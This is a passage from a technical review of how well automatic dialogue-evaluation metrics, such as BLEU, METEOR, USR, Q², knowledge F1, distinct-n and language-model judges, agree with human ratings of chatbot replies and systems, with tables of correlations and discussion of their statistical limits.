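
Later studies followed the approach of Liu and colleagues' 2016 study, which used casual exchanges from Twitter and the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help each other with technical problems on the Ubuntu operating system. Volunteers rated five replies to each of 20 conversations per dataset. Search programs had picked two of the replies from existing conversations, a chatbot had composed one, and the other two were a random line and the human-written reply. Since people had written nearly all of this text, the volunteers were mostly judging whether a reply fitted the conversation, not whether it was good English.

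The table gives Spearman correlations with the average rating from the 23 volunteers the researchers kept. BLEU-2 counts only single words and two-word sequences. METEOR also matches synonyms and words that share a stem. The embedding average represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar surroundings. It then compares the average list for the reply with the average list for the recorded reply.

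| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the volunteers against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the nine metrics in the study had a statistically significant correlation with human ratings on Ubuntu. Liu and colleagues suggest that a good answer there depends on specific technical words that chatbots seldom produced, and that acceptable answers may vary more than on Twitter. With 100 replies, the 95% interval around BLEU-2's correlation of 0.36 on Twitter is roughly 0.17 to 0.52. The gap between the two datasets is larger than chance would usually produce, although each figure comes from only 20 conversations. The two halves of the volunteers agreed almost perfectly, so unreliable ratings cannot explain the low correlations.

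The Twitter figures are also less reliable than they look. When the researchers removed punctuation and stop words, BLEU-2's correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20, so part of the agreement came from tokens that barely affect meaning. BLEU-4 scored only four replies above one billionth. Its correlation of 0.34 comes from the smoothing constant, which lets shorter matches slightly affect the score. That figure is Spearman's coefficient, which uses only the order of the scores, so tiny differences count as much as large ones. Pearson's r, which depends on the size of the differences, was 0.14.

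Length affected the metrics more than it affected the human ratings. Replies within about six words of the recorded reply's length averaged 0.17 on BLEU-1, and the rest averaged 0.10. The volunteers gave the two groups nearly the same average rating, 2.66 and 2.57.

A metric can also give two chatbots very different scores without agreeing with people about which replies are good. On Ubuntu, the embedding average was 0.58 for one chatbot and 0.13 for another, with margins of error of 0.003. The first chatbot may have been much better, but these scores don't show that, because the metric had shown no sign of agreeing with human ratings of Ubuntu replies.

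Liu and colleagues' result is evidence against scoring a reply by comparing it with a single recorded one. They did not test distinct-n or knowledge F1, so the result does not show how well the other kinds of metric work.

Word overlap agrees better with human ratings when a question has a definite answer. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), graduate students marked 1,200 answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect. An F1 score for words shared with a reference answer had a Spearman correlation of 0.47 with their verdicts. Recall alone, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply, reached 0.60. F1 also includes precision, the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, which lowers the score of a correct full-sentence reply when the reference is two words long. GPT-4, prompted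 to judge correctness, reached 0.67.

### The same metric on different data

*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* also found differences between datasets, like the one between Twitter and Ubuntu. It covers 23 metrics and ten sets of rated replies or conversations. Six of the ten sets include a recorded reply, so BLEU and similar metrics can run on them. The table gives response-level Spearman correlations for those six.

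Three of the metrics in the table are trained models that need no recorded reply. USR combines scores for fluency, relevance and use of background facts. GRADE scores how naturally the topics of the reply follow from those of the conversation. DEB is the language model BERT with further training on conversations and on irrelevant replies written to look relevant. The last column is the plain average of all the metrics' scores.

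| Rated replies | BLEU-4 | METEOR | USR | GRADE | DEB | Average of all metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Persona-Chat | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| ConvAI2 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| DailyDialog | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
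| DSTC6 (Twitter) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

BLEU-4's correlation with human ratings is 0.30 on Topical-Chat, in which people discuss news and trivia, and zero on EmpatheticDialogues, based on 300 replies each. USR's correlation ranges from 0.06 on DailyDialog to 0.50 on ConvAI2, so a developer who tested it on only one of these two datasets could judge it useless or fairly good, depending on the dataset.

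One explanation the paper offers is chatbot quality. The systems behind the Topical-Chat and DSTC6 replies were simple, and weak chatbots often produce replies unrelated to the conversation. These share few words with the recorded reply, so even a crude metric scores them low. The ConvAI2, DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues replies came from stronger systems, whose mistakes are harder to detect by counting words. If this explanation is right, overlap metrics will agree less with human ratings as chatbots improve. The Persona-Chat result fits it poorly, because those chatbots were also simple, yet BLEU-4's correlation with human ratings was only 0.09. The datasets also differ in topic, length and rating instructions, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

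USR's agreement with human ratings also depends on how a chatbot produces its replies. The correlation was 0.42 for replies selected from a stock of human-written lines, but only 0.15 for replies generated word by word. The lower figure is more relevant to current chatbots, which generate their replies.

Metrics also tend to do best on ratings that their own developers collected. One example is GRADE's 0.57 on ConvAI2. A more extreme one is HolisticEval, a metric built on the language model GPT-2, which reached 0.76 on its developers' ratings of coherence but −0.12 on the overall ratings for Topical-Chat. The developers may have trained the metric on similar conversations, designed it around faults they had noticed in that data, or adjusted its settings until the correlation rose. The correlation reported in the paper that introduces a metric is therefore likely to be higher than what others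 get on other data.

Averaging all the metrics gave steadier results than any single metric. Across the six datasets, the average had a mean correlation of 0.39 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for DEB, the best single metric by that measure. The average beat the best individual metric on only two datasets, Topical-Chat and Persona-Chat, but a different metric was best on almost every dataset, and nobody knows in advance which it will be. On DailyDialog, most of the metrics were nearly useless, and including them lowered the correlation to 0.15, from 0.36 for DEB alone, as the formula for composites would predict.

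### Overlap with background knowledge

Most studies of knowledge overlap measure faithfulness rather than overall quality. A reply is faithful if the background text supports everything it states. Counting shared words can measure this very well.

In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) collected ratings for 100 replies from each of six chatbots on Wizard of Wikipedia. Every chatbot received the conversation and a piece of evidence, usually a sentence or two, to base its reply on. Three people scored each reply from 1 to 5 on four questions: whether it was fluent, whether it answered the previous line naturally, whether the evidence supported all of it, and whether it was objective, with no personal opinions or experiences. The table shows Pearson correlations between these ratings and four simple measures.

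| Measure | Fluency | Relevance | Faithfulness | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the reply's words found in the evidence (precision) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Share of the evidence's words found in the reply (recall) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| No "I", "me" or "my" | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| A language model predicts that the evidence implies the reply | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

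The metric is little more than a word count, but its correlation of 0.83 with human ratings is among the highest for any response-level metric. The correlation is high partly because the study pooled replies from six chatbots that differed enormously in faithfulness, with average ratings from 2.48 to 4.64. The researchers had also used these same measures to steer some of the chatbots, which learned to produce replies with high precision. As a result, many replies copied the evidence closely, many ignored it, and few were difficult cases in between.

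The near-zero correlations with fluency mean very little, because all six chatbots averaged 4.99 or 5.00 for fluency and there were almost no differences for a metric to predict. Relevance varied somewhat more, with averages from 4.61 to 4.84, so its correlation of 0.05 is more worrying. In one example, a speaker mentions riding a unicycle, and the other is amazed because they have no sense of balance. A chatbot steered towards faithfulness answers, "unicycles have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking or trials." This reply is taken almost word for word from the evidence and doesn't respond to the remark.

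High overlap does not guarantee faithfulness either. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) quotes a chatbot that wrote, "in that time italian cuisine was influenced by french cuisine". This reverses the background text, which reads, "During that time, French cuisine was heavily influenced by Italian cuisine." The two sentences share nine words, counting "cuisine" twice, so the reply's F1 is 0.86.

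The Q² metric is meant to compare the facts in a reply with those in the background text. It picks out the names and noun phrases in the reply, and a language model writes a question that each one answers. For example, from "coffee is very acidic" it takes "coffee" and produces "What is very acidic?" A second model looks for the answer in the background text alone, and a third checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. If the background text describes coffee only as slightly acidic, the second model finds no answer and the question scores zero. The reply's score is the average of its question scores.

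The researchers tested Q² on existing ratings of how well 260 Topical-Chat replies used the background knowledge. Its Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.46, compared with 0.45 for the best version of USR and 0.39 for METEOR. The gaps were wider for Pearson correlation, which was 0.47 for Q², 0.32 for USR and 0.33 for METEOR. The comparison did not include Knowledge F1.

A second experiment used the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset. Three of the researchers marked replies from two chatbots as consistent or inconsistent with the background text. From 244 conversations that each had one consistent and one inconsistent reply, they built five simulated chatbots whose share of inconsistent replies was 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. They then checked whether each metric ranked the five in the right order, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times with new random draws.

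| Metric | Average Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q² | 0.98 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Knowledge F1 | 0.88 | 0.5 to 1 |
| BLEU, against the background text | 0.31 | −0.7 to 1 |

Knowledge F1 usually put the imaginary chatbots in nearly the right order. But these chatbots differed only in how often they got facts wrong, and the researchers had left out consistent replies that were only small talk, such as greetings. Real chatbots also differ in how much they chat, how long their replies are and how closely they copy the background text, all of which affect word overlap. Q² has trouble with small talk as well. For the reply "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue", it generated the question "What is purple?" and marked the reply down because the background text did not give "my favorite color" as the answer. It could not generate any usable question for about 20%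 of the replies in a random sample.

Knowledge F1 depends heavily on the length of the background text. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the text is often a single sentence. If it were a 200-word passage, a ten-word answer taken entirely from the passage would have a precision of 1 but an F1 of only 0.10, because it leaves out nearly all of the passage. A 40-word answer with ten words from elsewhere would have a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.25. The second answer has the higher F1 even though it is more likely to contain something unsupported.

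This seems to be what happened in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, which also had the graduate students judge whether a source passage supported each of 544 answers. One of its three question sets was conversational. The Spearman correlations with their judgements were:

| Measure | Correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Knowledge precision | 0.50 |
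| Knowledge recall | −0.14 |
| Knowledge F1 | −0.10 |
| Q² | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.55 |

Knowledge F1 did slightly worse than chance here, while precision, one of its two components, nearly matched GPT-4. The students found 85% of the answers fully supported, so these figures rest on only about 80 failures, but the gap between precision and F1 is far too large to be random. The paper argues that a good answer uses only part of a passage, so a metric should not penalize it for omitting the rest. The same applies to conversation, where someone with five facts about themselves doesn't need to mention all of them in one reply.

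Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, tested these metrics on many more replies. They argued that earlier comparisons, with a few hundred replies each, were too small to show how a metric handles unusual cases, and that a high correlation can hide a metric's reliance on the wrong clue. Their benchmark, BEGIN, has 12,288 replies from four chatbots on three datasets. Three annotators labeled each reply as fully supported by the background text, not fully supported by it, or too generic to be informative ("I don't know about that"). About 70% were not fully supported. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7.

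Because the annotators assigned categories rather than scores, the researchers compared how each metric's scores were distributed across the categories. Supported replies tended to score higher than unsupported ones on every metric that gives a score, including BLEU, ROUGE, knowledge F1, BERTScore (which compares words by meaning) and Q². The researchers then grouped the replies by how much they copied from the background text in unbroken stretches. On every one of these metrics, unsupported replies that copied heavily scored higher on average than supported replies that reworded the facts. Much of what the metrics measured was copying, which often accompanies faithfulness but is distinct from it. Among replies that copied little, only Q² still clearly separated supported from unsupported ones.

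The length of the background text also mattered here. These texts averaged 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, compared with 215 and 271 in the other two datasets, where supported and unsupported replies got almost the same scores. Rashkin and colleagues' 0.83 and Honovich and colleagues' 0.88 both come from Wizard of Wikipedia, where word overlap is most likely to work.

In conversation, people often go beyond the background text by adding opinions, jokes and stories about themselves. Dziri and colleagues cite analyses which found that over 60% of the human-written replies in these datasets contain something the text doesn't support. BEGIN's annotation rules count a reply with a personal story as unsupported. The typical generic reply also scored below the typical unsupported one on the overlap metrics, although a chatbot that admits it doesn't know is usually preferable to one that makes something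 up.

None of these four studies correlates knowledge F1 with an overall rating of the reply, so they do not support the idea that people would prefer replies with a higher knowledge F1. The studies support using knowledge precision to check faithfulness when the background text is short and the chatbots tend either to copy from it or to make things up.

### Human and language-model ratings of the same replies

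Ten years after Liu and colleagues' study, overlap with a recorded reply is still a standard way to report results for chatbots with a personality profile. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, show the problem with invented replies. If the recorded reply is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year", the same sentence with "No" in place of "Yes" gets a BLEU score of 89 out of 100. A good reply that uses different words, "Yeah, we go there every year — it's my favorite trip", gets 3 against a recorded reply with the same meaning.

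Zhang and Traum re-examined LAPDOG, a chatbot that looks up short stories to add detail to its profile, and a simpler version that uses no stories. LAPDOG's developers had trained it partly on BLEU, ROUGE and F1, and reported that it beat the simpler version on all three. F1 here measures word overlap with the recorded reply, not knowledge F1. Zhang and Traum found that the original program dropped some lines of each conversation and attributed others to the wrong speaker. The recorded reply might then make no sense as an answer to the preceding lines, and similarity to it would be a poor sign of quality however it was calculated.

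The researchers retrained both chatbots on intact conversations and then tested them on 20 conversations. For each conversation, two people and two language models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each chatbot's reply and the recorded human reply on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither language model is close to the best now available. The table gives Pearson correlations across the 40 chatbot replies.

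| | With person 1 | With person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The other person | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| o1 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| BLEU | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| F1 against the recorded reply | 0.07 | 0.17 |

With one exception, the language models agreed with each of the two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, while the overlap metrics hardly agreed with either rater. All raters and metrics scored the same 40 replies, so differences in data cannot explain this gap, though they might in a comparison between papers. Differences between human and machine writing cannot explain it either, because the correlations exclude the recorded human replies.

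Zhang and Traum acknowledge that their sample of 40 replies is small. The 95% interval around 0.56 runs from about 0.29 to 0.74, and the one around F1's 0.17 from −0.15 to 0.45. By the Williams test, the language models' correlations were significantly higher than the overlap metrics' in nine of twelve comparisons. The three exceptions all involved DeepSeek-R1 and the second human rater. That rater also agreed significantly more with the other human than with DeepSeek-R1, so the figures don't fully support the paper's conclusion that human and language-model ratings are statistically indistinguishable. One of the two human raters was Traum, and two raters are too few to show how people in general would respond. Larger studies are a better basis for deciding whether to trust language-model judges. The result for the overlap metrics agrees with what Liu and colleagues had found with 23 raters.

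On the intact conversations, LAPDOG still scored slightly higher than the simpler version on F1 (18.1 versus 17.2), but lower on BLEU and ROUGE-L. The two people and two models gave LAPDOG an average rating of 2.43 and the simpler version 2.71, a difference that was not statistically significant. The recorded human replies averaged close to 4.

### Variety, repetition and flow

None of these comparisons includes distinct-n, because it describes a body of text and is almost uninformative for a single reply. The reply "i don't know" has three different words, so it gets the maximum distinct-1 of 1.00. If a chatbot gives this answer to 100 different messages, each reply scores 1.00, but the pooled replies score 3 ÷ 300, or 0.01. Only the pooled score reflects the repetition that distinct-n was designed to measure. Most short replies repeat few words, so correlating distinct-1 with ratings of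 single replies would largely test whether people prefer shorter ones.

*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* lists distinct-n among the metrics it could not assess. It also omits one of HolisticEval's four parts, which measures how varied a chatbot's possible replies are, because calculating it requires access to the chatbot and the datasets contain only finished replies. Similarly, a rater who reads one reply to one message cannot tell whether the chatbot writes the same thing to everybody.

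Repetition within a conversation is also hard to catch. In most of these datasets, the earlier lines come from a conversation between two people and the chatbot contributes only the last one, so it has little chance to repeat itself, contradict what it said earlier about its job, or stay on one topic too long. Some studies also show raters very little of the conversation. BEGIN's annotators saw the background text, the reply and the single line before it, which is enough to judge whether the text supports the reply, but not whether the conversation is progressing.

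A few datasets allow a direct check of whether metrics that agree with human ratings of single replies also agree with ratings of whole conversations. The FED dataset contains conversations with chatbots and between people, and rates both single replies and whole conversations. The table shows Spearman correlations for four metrics that need no recorded reply. DynaEval was designed to score whole conversations.

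| Metric | Single replies | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| DynaEval | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| DEB | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| USR | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| HolisticEval | 0.13 | −0.30 |

DEB, one of the better metrics for single replies, did not correlate with people's ratings of whole conversations, and HolisticEval's correlation changed sign between replies and conversations. DynaEval did better on conversations than on replies, but this advantage did not hold on another set of 2,200 conversations between real users and a stronger group of chatbots. There, its correlation with human ratings was 0.10, and none of the twelve metrics tested exceeded 0.15.

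## Studies that rank whole systems

A developer choosing between two chatbots needs to know which is better on average, not which individual replies are good. Metrics usually agree with people more closely on this easier task. But the main dialogue tests cover only nine or ten systems each, so even a very high correlation can be imprecise.

### Why averaging raises correlations

Suppose that differences between chatbots account for 5% of the variation in people's ratings of single replies, and for 5% of the variation in a metric's scores. The other 95% depends on the message, the particular reply and the rater, and is unrelated between the ratings and the metric. Suppose also that the chatbots' true averages on the two measures correlate at 0.90. The earlier formula for the reliability of several raters' average also works for an average of several replies, and it gives these expected correlations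 for a study with many chatbots:

| Replies averaged per chatbot | Expected system-level correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 |

Averaging over more replies reduces random errors in both the metric's scores and the raters', but it would not remove a bias towards one system, such as XCOMET's overly high scores for the worst translation system.

People can rate only a limited number of outputs, but a program can easily score thousands more. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) shows that a new metric's system-level correlation rises as it scores more summaries from each system. Metrics also agree with each other better on averages. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) measured the novelty of 58,090 responses from language models, once with a language-model judge and once by comparing embeddings, the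 lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The two measures correlated at 0.91 across the averages of 60 experimental conditions, and less closely on individual outputs. The comparison had no human raters, so both measures could be making the same mistakes.

The drawback of ranking whole systems is that the sample size is the number of systems, however many replies go into each average. In *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), the correlations between metrics and human scores were fairly low at the sentence level but all statistically significant, while only one was significant at the system level.

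*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) adds that test collections often contain a system good or bad enough to inflate Pearson's r. An alternative from translation research is to count how often the metric gives the better of two systems the higher score. Ten systems make 45 pairs, but the pairs share systems, so they provide no more information than the ten systems do.

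### Knowledge F1 across nine systems

Shuster and colleagues calculated system-level correlations for nine chatbots in 2021. Eight of them looked up Wikipedia passages before replying. The ninth, a plain language model called BART-Large, relied only on its training. Members of the laboratory judged 100 replies from each chatbot on the four questions described earlier. For engagingness, they judged whether they wanted to continue the conversation, so this question is the closest of the four to an overall preference.

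The table gives Pearson correlations between those judgements and four metrics. Rare-word F1 measures overlap with the human-written reply but counts only infrequent words. Perplexity measures how badly a system predicts the human-written reply, so a lower value is better.

| Metric | Consistent | Engaging | Knowledgeable | Contains false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge F1 | 0.13 | −0.66 | 0.94 | −0.95 |
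| Rare-word F1 | 0.75 | −0.40 | 0.87 | −0.84 |
| F1 against the human reply | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.61 | −0.55 |
| Perplexity | −0.30 | 0.60 | −0.82 | 0.89 |

Ranking the systems by knowledge F1 gave almost the same order as human ratings of knowledge and false statements. Knowledge F1 hardly correlated with consistency, and systems that scored higher on it tended to be less engaging.

BART-Large did much worse than the other eight systems. Raters found 34% of its replies knowledgeable, compared with 81% to 98% for the others, and found false statements in 68%, compared with 8% to 22%. Its knowledge F1 on unfamiliar topics was 15.0, while the others scored between 21.1 and 25.5. Any metric that detects whether a chatbot looks things up would therefore get a high correlation here. The last column below leaves out BART-Large and uses Shuster and colleagues' scores for the other eight. The intervals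 are Fisher intervals computed from all nine systems.

| Correlation of knowledge F1 with | All nine systems | 95% interval | Without BART-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | 0.94 | 0.73 to 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Contains false statements | −0.95 | −0.99 to −0.77 | −0.72 |
| Consistent | 0.13 | −0.58 to 0.73 | −0.14 |
| Engaging | −0.66 | −0.92 to 0.01 | −0.56 |

A correlation of 0.72 is still good, but with only eight systems its confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.94. The study gives strong evidence that knowledge F1 can distinguish a chatbot that looks things up from one that doesn't, but weaker evidence that it can rank chatbots that all look things up.

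The raters could see the piece of knowledge that the human speaker had used, which is the same text that knowledge F1 compares replies against. Their ratings therefore probably agreed more closely with the metric than those of ordinary users would, since ordinary users don't see that text. The ratings and the metric scores also come from different conversations, so the correlations reflect each system's general tendencies and do not show whether a good reply gets a high score.

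The negative correlation with engagingness is less certain, because its interval just includes zero. The systems ranged only from 71% to 86% on this question, and each percentage is based on 100 replies, so its margin of error is about 8 points. But two comparisons within the study also suggest a negative relationship. Shuster and colleagues tested two of their designs, RAG-Token and FiD-RAG, with 5 retrieved passages and again with 25.

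| System | Passages | Knowledge F1 | False statements | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Token | 5 | 22.7 | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.1 | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 25.5 | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 22.3 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

In both designs, the version with the higher knowledge F1 made fewer false statements and was slightly less engaging. The researchers attribute the small losses to systems sticking too closely to the retrieved text. They also describe F1 against the human reply as a closer proxy for engagingness, but the correlation they report between the two is only 0.10.

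These nine chatbots, unlike the ones Honovich and colleagues simulated, also differed in how much people wanted to keep talking to them, and knowledge F1 was not useful for judging this.

### Distinct-1 across ten systems

Liu, Sabour and colleagues tested distinct-1 and their length-adjusted version on ten methods of training a chatbot. For each method, at least three crowdworkers scored the diversity of each of 100 groups of 15 replies. The researchers did this for two datasets, DailyDialog (everyday conversations) and OpenSubtitles (film subtitles).

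One method, AdaLab, is far from the others on both. Its distinct-1 on DailyDialog was 3.96%, and the next highest was 2.38%. The last row of the table shows Pearson's r recalculated from the published scores without AdaLab.

| Coefficient | DailyDialog, distinct-1 | DailyDialog, adjusted | OpenSubtitles, distinct-1 | OpenSubtitles, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
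| Spearman | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Kendall | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pearson without AdaLab | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The adjusted version did better in every comparison, as expected given the original's length bias. Two of the methods, CP and UL, had the same distinct-1 of 2.35% on DailyDialog, although UL's replies were longer. The adjusted score and the raters both ranked UL higher. But the improvement in Pearson's r is tiny, and the two versions correlate at 0.99 across the ten methods. By the Williams test, the difference between 0.67 and 0.70 is well short of significance (t = 0.9, where 2.36 is needed).

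The correlation of 0.67 has a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.91, and it falls by half when AdaLab is excluded. Among the other nine methods, distinct-1 predicts even the diversity ratings poorly. The LS method, for example, had the third-lowest distinct-1 on DailyDialog but the third-highest diversity rating. Part of the disagreement may arise because distinct-1 was computed over the whole test set of thousands of replies, while each rater saw 15 at a time and could not notice a phrase that recurred once in fifty replies.

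The workers rated only diversity. A chatbot that gave a different irrelevant answer to every message could have scored well with both the workers and the metric, so these correlations do not show that people prefer chatbots with a higher distinct-1. The researchers also removed any worker whose scores correlated below 0.65 with the average. This is reasonable if those workers were careless, but if some had a different idea of diversity, the correlations measure agreement only with the majority's idea. The instructions allowed such differences. The researchers thought a fixed standard was too hard to write, so they asked workers only to make their scores reflect the contrast between groups.

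### Newer tests of diversity measures

Researchers still use Distinct-n with large language models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), for example, calculates it and the adjusted version on ten outputs for each prompt. The worry now is often that a model gives the same answer whenever it is asked the same question, rather than one stock reply to every message.

A model can also repeat one idea in new words, which distinct-n is poorly suited to detecting. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) ran several measures on test sets from Tevet and Berant (2021). A crowdworker wrote five different continuations of a text, then picked one and paraphrased it five times. The continuations form a high-diversity set and the paraphrases a low-diversity one. The table gives each measure's Spearman correlation with this high or low label. SentBERT compares sentence embeddings.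 The paper's new measure uses a language model to calculate how hard each response is to predict after the others, and multiplies this by a score for how plausible the responses are.

| Test set and task | distinct-n | SentBERT | New measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConTest, completing a prompt | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| ConTest, writing a response | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| ConTest, finishing a story | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
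| McDiv_nuggets, completing a prompt | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| McDiv_nuggets, writing a response | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| McDiv_nuggets, finishing a story | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

Distinct-n's three correlations on McDiv_nuggets were almost exactly zero, which suggests that the dataset was limited to sets on which distinct-n could not help. If so, this result shows that texts can differ in content without differing in distinct-n, but not how often they do. ConTest is a fairer test, and distinct-n had the lowest correlation in all three of its tasks. Distinct-n did much better at detecting temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92, but random word choice raises the score whether or not the ideas vary.

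In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), eleven annotators looked at 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses, each pair to the same prompt, and judged whether a user would find the two meaningfully different. A measure of word overlap had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the majority verdict, and embeddings reached 0.78. Three language models used as judges reached 0.90 to 0.94 when given an explanation of what counts as a difference for each kind of task.

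The judges' advantage depended on the task. On factual questions with one correct answer, where two different answers can share nearly all their words, word overlap reached only 0.25, while all three judges agreed with the majority on every pair. On creative writing, word overlap reached 0.70, embeddings 0.79 and the judges 0.67 to 0.87. Each kind of task had only 15 pairs, so small differences between these figures mean little.

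Word overlap also fails when people care about method. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, had people judge 80 pairs of correct solutions to maths problems on whether both solutions in a pair used the same approach. Measures based on two-word sequences and on embeddings sometimes gave a higher diversity score to two versions of one approach than to two different approaches. Rewording a solution was enough to cause this. Embeddings do better when the ideas differ. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), three embedding measures agreed with five experts about which set of proposals was more diverse in 81% to 87% of comparisons.

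However, *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) reports that human diversity ratings correlate strongly with low BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR scores between branches of a story. Overlap measures may be adequate when some outputs nearly copy each other, but they seem to stop detecting differences in diversity above that level. In *One Model, Many Modes*, scores based on word sequences approached their maximum once a language-model judge rated diversity at 2 or 3 out of 5, while embedding distance kept rising up to 5.

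People may give a varied set of texts a low diversity rating if the texts are bad. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) used ratings from a language model partly for this reason. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories, and one of three training methods did relatively worse on their diversity ratings than on the automatic measure. The paper suggests that low story quality may explain the difference. If quality does affect diversity ratings, a measure of variety alone should not agree with them perfectly, and a high correlation may partly reflect quality.

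### Live conversations with ten chatbots

In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk to chatbots directly, whereas the studies described so far asked people about prepared texts. The ten chatbots were five models, each with and without an invented personality. Each worker held six conversations on topics they chose and typed at least ten messages in each. After each conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with each of seven statements, such as that the chatbot was fun, stayed on topic or kept repeating itself.

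One of the six partners was a deliberately broken chatbot that gave random replies with some of the words swapped. The researchers dropped any worker who did not rate it significantly lower than the others, which removed 30% of the workers in the first run and 44% in the second. They also standardised each worker's scores to adjust for harsh and lenient raters.

The overall score is the average of the seven ratings, with "robotic" and "repetitive" reversed so that higher is always better. The two runs, with 1,075 and 838 usable conversations, gave overall scores that correlated at 0.969 across the ten chatbots. A perfect metric could therefore have reached a correlation of about 0.98 with these scores, so random error in the ratings cannot explain a metric's poor result.

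Systems that scored higher on overlap metrics tended to have lower overall scores. The Pearson correlations with the overall score were −0.88 for BLEU-4, −0.71 for BLEU-1, −0.80 for ROUGE-L, −0.82 for a BLEU variant called GLEU and −0.32 for METEOR. All but METEOR's are statistically significant, even with ten systems. The researchers calculated these metrics on a standard set of recorded conversations because a live conversation has no recorded reply to compare with.

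The reversal may arise because the six best-rated chatbots pick their replies from lines that people wrote, while the other four compose theirs word by word. Composed replies tend towards common phrases, which share words with almost any recorded reply. If this is the cause, the negative correlations might not appear among chatbots of one kind. Even so, Ji and colleagues point out that two dialogue contests had used automatic metrics to decide which entries human judges would see, and so may have eliminated the best ones.

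Metrics that need no recorded reply did better, though not consistently. FED uses a language model to estimate how likely certain compliments ("Wow that is really interesting") and complaints ("Stop repeating yourself!") are as the next line of the conversation, and it scores the conversation higher if the compliments are more likely. USR-DR(f) is one of the three parts of USR. A positive figure in the table always means that the chatbots people rated better also tended to do better on the metric.

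| Human rating | FED | USR | USR-DR(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.59 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| Interesting | 0.03 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Fun | −0.34 | −0.38 | 0.03 |
| Consistent | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Fluent | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.15 |
| Stays on topic | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Not robotic | 0.53 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| Not repetitive | 0.84 | −0.71 | −0.57 |

The FED column shows results for the smaller of two language models; with the larger one, the overall correlation was 0.53. With ten chatbots, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant. Of the 48 correlations calculated for these metrics and their variants, seven passed that threshold, though two or three could have done so by chance.

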